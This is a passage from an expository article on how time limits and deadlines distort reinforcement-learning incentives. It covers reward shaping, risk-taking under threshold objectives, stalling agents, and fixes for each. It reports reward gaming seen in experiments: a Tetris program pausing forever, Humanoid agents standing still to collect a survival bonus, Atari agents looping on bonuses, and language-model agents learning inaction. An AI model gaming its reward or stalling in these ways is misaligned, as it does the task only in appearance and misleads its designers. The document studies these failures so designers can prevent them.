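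Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including at a time limit. The robot then loses the 3 at the last step. A state can keep its usual potential whenever the agent only passes through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition takes back the potential the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state to take back its potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the program learns the potential from data, the designer has to set this final potential to zero explicitly.

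Grześ's condition, which sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, preserves the optimal policy of the original problem along with any bad incentives in it, so it is right only if the original objective is right. Suppose the machine's potential is minus the costs still to come. Shaping then subtracts 10 from the agent's reward as soon as it runs the machine hot and adds back 1 at each later step. The potential left at the end equals the terminal value that stopped the hot runs. Setting it to zero adds back the rest of the 10 at the last step, and the agent goes back to running the machine hot.

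The condition also assumes that the learning rule counts nothing after the episode stops. In an open-ended task, the rule should bootstrap at a cut-off, and the shaped value it adds is already lower by Φ(s_N). This cancels the leftover potential, so setting that potential to zero would introduce an error.

Some researchers accept a changed policy to speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero potentials at the end of episodes because they guide the agent more strongly, and reports that its full procedure still converges to an optimal policy.

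### Leftover stock and stored energy

This problem also arises in production planning. Forecasts become less accurate further into the future, so managers often plan only a few periods ahead, and the cheapest short plan always ends with no stock. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng, 2001) calls the resulting errors end-effects and proposes giving leftover stock a value in the plan.

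Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans (2002), in *A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, repeated their tests by simulation. In the simplest case, demand is 100 units per period, each production run costs 800 to set up, and holding a unit for one period costs 1. The best schedule makes 400 units every four periods, at an average cost of 350 per period. A two-period plan without a terminal value makes only 200 units and costs 450 per period, or 28.6% more. Fisher and colleagues' formula values 200 leftover units at 600. Making 400 units costs 1,300 over the two periods, or 700 after subtracting that value, compared with 900 for making 200. The two-period plan therefore makes 400 units, as the best schedule does.

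With constant demand, plans that valued leftover stock were optimal at every length tested, from 2 to 20 periods. Among plans that ignored its value, a four-period plan was optimal, but even a 19-period plan cost 4.6% more than the minimum. The pattern was less clear when demand varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The table shows how far each method's cost exceeded the minimum.

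| Periods planned | No value for leftover stock | Leftover stock valued | Plan extended with average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In three-period plans, the terminal value nearly tripled the excess cost. It helped at five and ten periods, but so did the method in the last column, which extends the plan using expected demand. Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans conclude that much of the benefit comes from knowing what future demand will be like. In their test with the strongest seasonal swings, six-period plans cost 2.9% too much without a terminal value, 2.4% with one and 0.9% with the extended plan. The terminal-value formula used an average of upcoming demand, while the extended plan followed its expected rise and fall.

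Operators of batteries and other energy stores face the same difficulty. If prices are positive, a one-day plan earns the most by selling all the stored energy before the day ends. A common safeguard is to require the store to end each day at the level where it began. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, tested this rule on four simulated stores over three months of Danish electricity prices. Compared with planning far enough ahead, it reduced profit by 16% to 127%. The worst result was for a slow store that leaked energy, which lost €10.86 instead of earning €40.76 because the rule kept it near half full when it should have stayed close to empty. Planning two days ahead and carrying out only the first day reduced profit by 0.1% to 49%, while planning five days ahead reduced it by at most 0.2%.

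Prat and colleagues also found a way to check whether a plan is long enough without estimating a terminal value. The operator solves the planning problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount of energy at the end of the first day, the plan is long enough, and no value placed on the leftover energy could improve that day's schedule. In their data, plans had to be as long as 410 hours, and for some price patterns no plan is long enough. The check also assumes that the store will keep operating. Close to decommissioning, leftover energy loses its value, and running the store down is the right decision.

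## Taking risks to reach a target before the deadline

Under a threshold objective, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its total score reaches a target by the deadline and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of success. The margin by which it beats or misses the target doesn't affect the reward. To maximise the probability of success, an agent may have to gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, even if this lowers its expected score.

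Suppose that at each step an agent can make a safe move, which adds 1 point, or a risky move, which adds 3 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The risky move adds 0.9 points on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score always plays safe. For a threshold objective, let Wₖ(d) be the best chance of making up a deficit of d points in k steps. W₀(d) is 1 if d is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. For larger k,

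Wₖ(d) = max [ Wₖ₋₁(d−1), 0.3 Wₖ₋₁(d−3) + 0.7 Wₖ₋₁(d) ]

The first term is for the safe move and the second is for the risky one. The table lists the better move and the chance of success.

| Points short | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risky, 0.30 | Safe, 1.00 | Either, 1.00 |
| 3 | Risky, 0.30 | Risky, 0.51 | Safe, 1.00 |
| 4 | Either, 0 | Either, 0.30 | Either, 0.51 |
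| 5 | Either, 0 | Risky, 0.09 | Risky, 0.36 |

In a simple example, a safe move always adds 1 point, and a risky move adds 3 points with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. An agent that is three points short with three steps left is certain to reach the target by playing safe. If it is three points short with only two steps left, it needs a risky move to succeed. Playing safe first leaves it one try, with a 0.3 chance of success. Taking the risk immediately allows a second try if the first fails, which raises the chance to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Two safe moves would add 2 points but could never reach the target, while taking risks until one succeeds and then playing safe adds 1.83 points on average.

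The state has to include the score so far as well as the remaining time. With two steps left, for example, the agent should play safe if it is two points short and gamble if it is three short.

The threshold agent also gives up expected score to protect a lead. If the risky move works with probability 0.4, it adds 1.2 points on average, and an agent that maximises its expected score makes that move at every step. Three points short with three steps left, that agent scores 3.6 on average but reaches the target with probability only 0.784. The threshold agent still makes three safe moves, so it scores exactly 3 and always reaches the target.

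### Bold play

In 1965, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who tries to reach a target fortune and wins or loses the amount staked on each bet. Bold play means staking just enough to reach the target with one win, or everything if the gambler has less than that. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins and Savage proved that bold play gives the best chance of reaching the target, even with no deadline, if each bet wins with a fixed probability below 1/2. Unfavourable bets lose money on average, so the gambler should make few of them.

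If the odds favour the gambler, bold play is a mistake unless time is short. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler with $100 who wants $200 and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Staking everything takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time. Staking $1 at a time almost always succeeds but takes 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the current fortune succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds.

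Their recursion for a gambler with a deadline has the same form as the one for points. The table below applies it to a smaller case, with $2 in hand and a target of $4. The last column shows the best chance of reaching the target if no stake may exceed $1.

| Rounds left | Best first stake | Chance of success | Chance with a $1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | $2 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
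| 3 | $1 | 0.648 | 0.360 |
| 4 | $1 | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| 6 | $1 | 0.671 | 0.616 |
| No deadline | $1 | 0.692 | 0.692 |

Investors can change their stakes continuously, and for them the effect becomes extreme. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives a formula due to Sid Browne for the share of wealth to hold in a risky asset to maximise the chance of reaching a target by time T. If x is the fraction of the target already reached, after allowing for interest, the share is

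φ(ν) / [ σ √(T−t) Φ(ν) ], where Φ(ν) = x

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, φ is its density and σ is the asset's volatility. With half the target reached and a volatility of 20% a year, the investor should hold 2 times their wealth in the asset with four years left, 4 times with one year left and 8 times with three months left, borrowing the difference. The share grows without limit as the deadline approaches, but drops to zero once the investor reaches the target.

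### A statistical test with a deadline

*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent on a threshold objective from statistics. A statistician wants to show that the mean of data with values between 0 and 1 differs from a given number m. They can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough but can collect at most N observations.

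The test is a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth 1 and chooses a stake λ before each observation X. The observation then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m). The statistician rejects m if the wealth reaches 20. If the mean is m, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20, and so raising a false alarm, is at most 5% whatever the strategy. If the mean is not m, the aim is to reach 20 within N observations. Taga and colleagues treat this as a finite-horizon control problem whose state is the time and the logarithm of the wealth.

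Kelly betting is a common choice when there is no deadline. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet, and therefore the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and m is 0.5. The largest allowed stake, 2, gives the highest average wealth, but the bettor loses everything the first time X is 0. The Kelly stake is 0.4, which multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. The expected logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.020 per observation, so getting from 1 to 20 takes roughly 149 observations.

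With only 20 observations left, Kelly betting has a 0.00086 chance of reaching the target. It succeeds only if the data start with seventeen 1s, or with eighteen 1s and a single 0. A stake of 1.5 multiplies wealth by 1.75 or 0.25, so six 1s at the start are enough, and the chance of success is 0.13. The largest stake has a lower chance, 0.078, because it succeeds only if the first five observations are all 1s.

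Taga and colleagues also give a general condition for betting more than Kelly when behind. The growth needed per remaining step must exceed Kelly's average growth, and even an unbroken run of Kelly wins must take more than half the remaining steps to reach the target. The two stakes are then compared by how unusual the data would have to be for each to achieve the needed growth, measured by relative entropy, which compares one probability distribution with another. The larger stake is at least as good if its relative entropy is below half of Kelly's by more than a correction for short horizons. In the example, the larger stake's relative entropy is 0.081 and half of Kelly's is 0.132. The correction, which the example leaves out, is about 1.3 with 20 steps left, so the general condition doesn't cover this case. The evidence for the larger stake is the direct calculation of the two probabilities.

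A bettor who is ahead can improve the chance of reaching the target by staking less than Kelly. In another of their examples, X is 1 with probability 0.99, m is 0.2, five observations remain and wealth must grow about 55-fold. Kelly betting reaches the target after three 1s, but a single 0 among the first three observations puts it out of reach, so the chance of success is 0.970. Staking three quarters of the Kelly amount also reaches the target after three 1s and can recover from one 0, which raises the chance to 0.999.

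Between these cases, their Theorem 3.1 shows that a bettor should stay close to Kelly. Let T be the number of steps left, L Kelly's average growth per step, and D the distance to the target in log wealth. The expected margin is then Δ = TL − D. If B is the largest possible change in log wealth in one step, the theorem has two parts:

- if Δ ≥ B√(8T ln T), Kelly betting succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/T;
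- if Δ ≤ ρεT − B√(8T ln 2), a policy succeeds with probability at most 1/2 if, at every point, at least a fraction ρ of its bets so far have been far from Kelly and each of those has given up at least ε of average growth.

In the paper's numerical example, X equals 1 with probability 0.7, m = 0.5 and 50,000 steps remain. Kelly's stake is 0.8, and its growth is 0.082 per step. If at least 80% of a policy's stakes are 0.2 or lower, each of those stakes reduces growth by at least 0.047 compared with Kelly's. Both parts of the theorem then apply when the margin is between 1,442 and about 1,520. At 1,475, Kelly betting succeeds with probability at least 0.99998, while the other policy succeeds with probability at most 0.5. The paper gives 1,475 as the distance D, but the conditions hold only if it is the margin Δ, which makes D about 2,640. A 5% test starts at a distance of ln 20, or about 3,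 where the two conditions can't both hold in this example. The theorem therefore gives little guidance for a test with 100 observations.

For tests of that length, Taga and colleagues used backward induction to map the best of three stakes: half of Kelly, Kelly and the maximum. With a true mean of 0.40 and m = 0.45, Kelly is best in a central band of the map. Half of Kelly is best when wealth is ahead of schedule, and the maximum stake is best when wealth is behind. When m is 0.41, which is harder to distinguish from the true mean, the region for half of Kelly disappears and the region for the maximum stake grows.

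This map requires the true distribution, which a statistician doesn't know. Taga and colleagues therefore trained a DQN agent on about 550,000 simulated tests with deadlines of 100 to 350 observations. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold in time and 0 otherwise. Its 22 inputs included the time left, the distance to the threshold and summaries of the data so far. It learned roughly the same three regions, although it was more cautious early on, when it had little data for estimating the Kelly stake. They then tested it without further training on six real datasets of DNA measurements and humidity readings. On five datasets, it had the highest chance of rejecting m by the deadline, and on the sixth it came very close to the best method. They drew the observations independently from each dataset, so the results don't show how it would handle readings that depend on earlier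 ones.

*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradually raising the stakes isn't always the best response to a deadline. If the bettor can choose any fair bet, the best policy for normally distributed data never rejects the null hypothesis before the deadline, and it has the same power as an ordinary fixed-sample test. It still stakes everything on the last observation, and the bettor's wealth always ends at either 20 or 0. In the paper's simulations, an older method, STaR-Bets, which recalculates its stake from the time left and the remaining distance to the target, typically beat a simple schedule based on Taga and colleagues' work. The simulations did not include the DQN agent.

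### Late risks in sport and investment

Ice hockey teams that are losing near the end of a game often replace their goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes both sides more likely to score, but conceding again matters little to a team that is about to lose anyway. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) finds that scoring in the National Hockey League rises to more than three times its average rate at the end of games, and suggests this tactic as a possible reason. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) cites research by Beaudoin and Swartz, who found that coaches usually pull their goalkeepers too late.

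Soccer data show the downside of such risks more directly. *How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?* (2012) examined matches in which the home team trailed by one goal. After the 85th minute, the away team was more likely to score again than the home team was to equalise. The change came entirely from a rise in the away team's scoring rate, which suggests that the home team weakened its defence in order to attack, but did not score more.

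A leading team can improve its chance of winning by reducing the variation in the score. In basketball, a team that leads by three points in the final seconds can deliberately foul an opponent, giving away two free throws to prevent a three-point shot. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) cites a study that found this generally worthwhile, even though it loses the team points on average. It also describes evidence that players take more risks when they trail, as they should, and when they have a large lead, which the threshold objective can't explain.

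Fund managers face a yearly deadline because new investment tends to flow to the funds with the best results in a calendar year. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the second half than funds that were ahead. A manager near the bottom of the rankings has much to gain from a lucky bet, because inflows rise steeply only towards the top (*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, 2024).

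Later studies disagree about how common this behaviour is. Karoui and Meier found only weak evidence that managers were gambling to catch up. They found that most changes in a fund's volatility came from changes in the volatility of the assets it already held, so a fund can become riskier in the second half without its manager making any trades. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* found the opposite pattern among British funds run by the same company, where the better performers took on more risk. It suggests that the losing managers held back in falling markets because they feared for their jobs. A manager who can be dismissed for a large loss does not have a pure threshold objective.

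### When only the target matters

Gambling when behind is the right decision if reaching the target is really all that matters. The clearest case is the statistical test, where the bettor's wealth is imaginary and the limit on false alarms holds for every strategy, so a reckless bet can at worst cause the test to miss a real difference. In the points game, an agent that needs three points in two steps to pass an exam should also take the 51% chance.

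The argument is weaker when the designer chose the target as a convenient measure of something else. Suppose 100 agents are each three points short with two steps left. If they gamble, about 51 reach the target and the group scores about 183 points. If they play safe, none reach it, but the group scores 200. An owner who sells the points would prefer the second result, but counting the agents that reached the target would make the first look much better.

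Under a threshold objective, all actions are also equally good once the result is settled. An agent that is seven points short with two steps left, like the car that can no longer reach its exit in time, has no reason to avoid damage, and one that has already secured the target has no reason to do any more useful work. Clerico and colleagues mark a "hopeless region" on their maps where further betting has no value. What the bettor does there doesn't matter because the money isn't real, but a robot in the same position could still do harm.

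### Partial credit, variance penalties and limits

The most direct fix is to reward partial success. Suppose the agent that is three points short receives a reward of 1 for each point, up to three. With two steps left, two safe moves earn 2, while starting with a gamble earns at most 1.6 on average, so the agent plays safe and gives up its 51% chance of reaching the target. Rewarding every point, even beyond the target, and adding a bonus for reaching it is less effective, because gambling then lowers the expected score by only 0.17 points and a bonus of more than a third of a point makes it worthwhile.

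A designer can also reward earlier success more than later success. Clerico and colleagues compared three rewards for tests of this kind. With a hard deadline at step 30 and a restricted set of bets, the best policy bet more and more aggressively as the deadline approached. A reward that fell smoothly around step 30 made this increase more gradual. An exponentially decaying reward made the policy almost constant over time, except near the rejection threshold.

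An agent with a decaying reward may take large risks from the start. For normal data with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, tested against a mean of zero, the Kelly bet is 0.25. Clerico and colleagues' approximate rule for a reward that decays over 8 steps sets the bet at 1.25. With that bet, wealth tends to shrink and has at most a 17% chance of ever reaching 20, whereas Kelly betting is certain to reach it eventually. The decay must take at least 32 steps for the rule to be certain of eventually reaching 20. When Taga and colleagues retrained their agent with rewards for early rejection, it rejected sooner but was less likely to reject by the deadline.

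*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) warns that adding the same amount to the reward for every step can drastically change the best policy if episode length is random. For example, if the episode stops when the agent reaches the target, a reward for every step gives the agent a reason to delay.

A penalty on variance discourages gambling directly. In the points game, gambling until a risky move succeeds gives a final score with a variance of 3.34. If the designer subtracts 0.16 from the objective for each unit of variance, the penalty outweighs the 0.51 chance of success, and the agent plays safe. But the penalty also discourages useful risks. The risky move that works with probability 0.4 adds 0.2 more points on average than the safe move, but its variance is 2.16. With a penalty of only 0.1 points per unit of variance, an agent that otherwise maximises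 its expected score would avoid this move. Variance is also harder to handle by backward induction, because the variance of a total is not an expected sum of rewards.

The designer can instead limit the size of a gamble or forbid actions that the agent can't undo. In the table for the gambler with $2, a $1 limit lowers the chance of success from 0.648 to 0.360 with three rounds left, but only from 0.671 to 0.616 with six. Limits therefore reduce the chance of success most just before the deadline, when the agent also has the strongest incentive to gamble. Banning risky actions only at the end can make the agent gamble earlier. If the points game forbids the risky move at the last step, an agent that is three points short with two steps left gambles immediately, and its chance of success falls from 0.51 to 0.30.

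Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, use a limit of this kind for a household saving for retirement and for an emergency. In Browne's formula, the risky share grows without bound near the deadline, and they cap the household's investments to prevent this. The cap also limits how far the household can make up for a late start by taking more risk. In their model, a household that starts saving at 25 with $100,000 does about as well, on a weighted average of its chances of meeting the two goals, as one that starts at 50 with $1.07 million.

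## Stalling until the time limit

A deadline can also make an agent stall, which means it lets time run out because finishing the task, ending the episode or taking a risk would reduce its reward. A sports team does much the same when it runs down the clock to protect a lead, but an agent can stall without a target or an opponent.

Some agents sit idle because they can't act usefully, and they gain nothing from the delay. Many Atari games start only when the player presses a particular button, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that agents can get stuck for a long time because they don't press it. In BattleZone, an emulator bug froze play, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

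Waiting can also be the right decision. *Let it Cook* (2026) describes agents that learn when they can wait without losing task reward. In one task, a handwritten policy stood idle while soup cooked, and an agent trained to add waits to that policy learned to take a single 15-step wait during that time. An agent trained from scratch used the time to fetch the dish. In both cases the soup is ready at the end of the delay, whereas a stalling agent waits only for the time limit.

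### What it costs to finish

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each step it stays active, 10 points for finishing its task, and no points for failing. Finishing or failing ends the episode, and that step earns no step reward. The table gives the totals with 100 steps left and shows what happens if the step reward becomes a penalty.

| What the agent does | 1 point per step | −1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
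| Finishes now | 10 | 10 |
| Finishes on the last step | 109 | −89 |
| Never finishes | 100 | −100 |
| Fails now | 0 | 0 |

If each step gives a positive reward and the time limit is 100 steps, the agent's best plan is to idle for 99 steps and finish on the last one. A larger reward for finishing doesn't change this, because the agent collects it whether it finishes early or late.

As in the Last Moment problem, a time-unaware agent whose observations stay the same while it idles must have the same probability of finishing at every step. A probability of 1% earns about 69 points on average, and any probability above zero earns less than the 100 points for never finishing. In an episode of 18 steps or fewer, some chance of finishing would earn more than never finishing. Showing this agent the clock raises its best total by only 9 points, but changes its best policy from never finishing the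 task to finishing it.

A step penalty removes the reason to stall but can give the agent a reason to fail quickly. If the task takes 30 steps, completing it earns −29 + 10 = −19, while failing immediately earns 0. The agent therefore looks for the quickest way to end the episode, such as the stairwell that ended the delivery robot's shift. To prevent this, the reward for finishing would have to be more than 29 points. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) also warns about time penalties in environments where failure ends the episode, and notes that their size is hard to choose because a large penalty can overwhelm the rest of the reward.

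### When the sign of the reward is enough

In some benchmarks, an agent needs to know little more than whether long episodes are good or bad. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant penalty is enough to make the agent drive up it. CartPole ends when a pole falls over, so the agent learns to keep the pole upright if it receives a constant bonus. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, a reward-learning algorithm can solve both by learning only the reward's sign.

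This complicates research on imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a given reward. One popular method, GAIL, trains a network to estimate how closely each step resembles the expert's, as a number D between 0 and 1. Programmers then convert D into a reward with a formula such as −log(1−D), which is always positive, or log(D), which is always negative. At D = 0.5, these give 0.69 and −0.69. The choice of formula therefore adds an unintended survival bonus or step penalty.

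*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that the positive formula works well in environments that require a survival bonus, and that the negative formula cannot learn such a bonus. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), GAIL with the negative formula failed when an environment had several ways to end an episode. The library's documentation also cites an experiment in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

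A step penalty is therefore safest when only success can end an episode early, and a survival bonus is safest when only failure can. A penalty suits MountainCar for this reason. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), a reward of −1 per step gave the learner information on every move, so finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty. Step penalties also remain common in automated proof search. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) penalizes each step of a security protocol proof by 1 and adds penalties for slow computations.

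### Standing still for 5,000 points

Simulated walking robots often get a bonus for every time step on which they haven't fallen. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments with γ = 1, this bonus led the time-unaware Hopper agent to stay in place. It could have earned more reward by hopping forward, but a fall would have ended the bonus.

The bonus is much larger for Humanoid, which gets 5 points per step. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that a Humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Earlier researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. Standing still easily passes the first and nearly reaches the second, so the paper set its threshold at 6,000.

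Its own algorithm, which searches directly for good policy weights, also found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Unlike the policy in the arithmetic example, these were probably only local optima. Walking yields more reward in the end, but a robot that is learning to walk falls early and loses the rest of its bonus. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour in Humanoid and the same remedy.

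Removing the bonus doesn't always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, using a different learning algorithm, and excluded the bonus from all test scores. The agents trained with a bonus of 1 did much better than the others. Without a bonus, a basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and the agents learned to fall forward instead. With a bonus of 5, they learned to balance but never stepped forward.

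Even a small constant reward per step can push an agent strongly towards survival. In one experiment in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with a reward of 1 per step minus a term for effort had an estimated survival probability of 0.691. Otherwise identical agents trained only to survive did no better, at 0.683.

### Pausing, circling and refusing to serve

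In 2013, a computer scientist wrote a program that plays Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increase certain numbers in the console's memory. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed. The program used search instead of reinforcement learning, but the incentive to stall was the same, because every move except pausing led to a loss. In Bubble Bobble, the program also paused when its prospects looked poor, but there the wait was useful. It kept searching for about a thousand frames until it found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters.

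In the Atari games Tennis and Pitfall!, random play loses more points than it wins. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that many simple agents therefore learn to stay put, though some newer agents had overcome this. In Tennis, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving.

Other agents stall by collecting rewards without progressing through the game. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their Bank Heist agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out, because the bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level. They saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The training code also distorted these agents' rewards by clipping each one to between −1 and 1, so a large reward for real progress counted no more than a small bonus.

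Time limits on Atari episodes began as a practical measure. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, ended each episode at game over or after 5 minutes of play. Many later researchers allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so the longer limit gives a score about six times as high.

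Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit by scoring the Rainbow-IQN agent as a percentage of human world records. Its average over 58 games was 17.6% with a 5-minute limit, 20.2% with 30 minutes and 30.9% with no limit. It beat the record in zero, one and four games respectively. The median changed far less, from 2.6% to 3.1%, so most of the increase in the average came from a few games where the agent could keep scoring for a long time.

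They argue against capping the length of play, partly because agents still don't serve in Tennis when there is a cap. They propose instead ending an episode after 5 minutes without any reward, with an overall limit of 100 hours. The 5-minute rule ends an episode if the emulator freezes or the agent never serves, but an agent that repeats a loop and collects a small reward every minute could continue for the full 100 hours.

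### Language-model agents that avoid acting

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on customer-service and system-administration tasks, with penalties for mistakes that a program can check, such as acting before completing a required step. An agent that does nothing makes no such mistakes. When they trained with penalties alone and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, a failure they call the inaction trap.

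A reward for success may not prevent stalling if the agent never succeeds. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above average. If all of them fail, only the penalties distinguish them, so the attempt that did the least can score highest. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress. They also reward the correct alternative to each forbidden action and start training with a few demonstrations of it.

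With this method, a small model made 0.66 harmful actions per episode on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 3.71 for a model rewarded only for success. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with the other model's 4 or so, so it had not become passive. But both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would hold back a more capable agent.

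A designer can also reward delay on purpose. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains language models to use their time budgets well. If a model finishes by its deadline T and earns some task reward, it also gets a bonus of λ sin(πt/2T), where t is the time it took. After the deadline, it gets no reward. Answering halfway through the budget earns 71% of the maximum bonus, and answering at 90% earns 99%. Since the formula doesn't distinguish thinking from idling, a model that already has the right answer halfway through can still gain by waiting. Waiting until the last moment adds very little, and a slight delay at that point would lose the model its whole reward.

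### Recognising a stall in the logs

The simplest sign of stalling is that many episodes last exactly until the time limit. Successful agents can also reach the limit, for example by balancing a pole for all 1,000 steps or playing Atlantis without dying. Plotting each part of the reward by step helps distinguish stalling from success. A Humanoid that stands still collects 5 points at every step from its bonus and almost nothing for moving forward. The agent in the arithmetic example would receive a reward of 1 on each of the first 99 steps and 10 on the last.

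Another test is to change the time limit. For example, if the agent can finish within the original limit of 100 steps, the designer can double the limit to 200. As a further check, the designer can then retrain the agent without the step reward.

| Reason for the delay | Limit of 100 | Limit of 200 | Retrained without the step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling, time-aware | Finishes at step 100 | Finishes at step 200 | No longer gains by delaying |
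| Stalling, time-unaware | Never finishes | Never finishes | Learns to finish |
| Waiting for something that takes 60 steps | Finishes soon after step 60 | Finishes soon after step 60 | Still waits about 60 steps |
| Unable to finish | Never finishes | Never finishes | Never finishes |

These patterns apply to agents that have learned their tasks well. The designer should retrain the agent at each limit or use limits from its training, because an unfamiliar limit can change its behaviour for other reasons.

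### Comparing the repairs

The next table shows the arithmetic example with four possible fixes, again with 100 steps left. Each row makes one change to the original rewards.

| Change | Finish now | Finish on the last step | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing earns 150 | 150 | 249 | 100 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No step reward | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Step reward continues after finishing | 109 | 109 | 100 |

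Raising the reward for finishing gives the time-unaware agent a reason to finish, but the agent still delays. Its best policy finishes with a probability of about 3% at each step and earns 174 on average. The time-aware agent still waits until the end.

Discounting prevents stalling if the reward for finishing exceeds 1/(1−γ), the discounted value of collecting 1 point per step forever. At γ = 0.99, finishing must earn more than 100 points. Machado and colleagues note that Atari researchers usually train agents with discounted rewards but evaluate them on the undiscounted score, and that discounting discourages agents from postponing points. However, discounting also makes the agent give less weight to other rewards that take a long time to reach.

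Removing the step reward makes early and late finishes equally good, and a slight discount then favours the early one. But the walking experiments show that removing it is risky, because a robot may need some bonus to learn to stay upright. A designer can instead penalise the agent only when it gets close to the limit. *WebSeer* (2025), which trains a search agent, applies no penalty up to a safe output length, so the agent has no pressure to shorten outputs below it. Beyond that length, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at the hard limit.

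The method in the last row of the table gives the agent the step reward for the remaining time, so it loses no reward by finishing early. The designer should not give this reward after a failure, or the agent would lose nothing by failing either. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* applies a similar idea to imitation learning by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that this removes the bias towards seeking or avoiding the end, but also turns a finite-horizon task into an infinite-horizon one and requires extra states in the environment.

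The documentation for the imitation library recommends a simpler approach: making every episode the same length whatever the agent does. By default, the library blocks training GAIL and two related methods on episodes that can end early. Unlike a learned reward for the final state, a fixed length also prevents the algorithm from learning the task from episode endings alone.

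## Running a policy for longer or shorter than it was trained

A designer who suspects that an agent is stalling can retrain it at several time limits. But once the agent is in use, its time limit may change without any retraining. The limit may become longer or shorter, be removed, or stay unknown until shortly before the episode ends.

### When the limit changes

The delivery robot learned its policy in ten-step shifts. The table gives its total reward when it runs the same policy in shifts of other lengths.

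| Steps in the shift | Best possible | Always repeats, no clock | Clock shows steps taken | Clock shows steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Without a clock, the robot acts the same way in every shift and always wastes two drives at the end. With a clock that shows the steps taken, it makes mistakes once the shift length changes. It drives back needlessly in the six-step shift, and it stops one delivery too soon in the fourteen-step shift if it keeps waiting once the count passes ten. An agent that counts its own steps has the same problem.

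A clock that shows the steps left gives the best total in all three shifts. In the fourteen-step shift, this assumes that the robot acts sensibly at readings from 14 down to 11, which never appeared in training. A table has no learned values for these readings, and although a neural network produces an output for them, nothing in the training data ensured that it would be correct. Here the new readings cover only one round trip, after which the robot is empty-handed at the depot with ten steps left, as at the start of every training shift.

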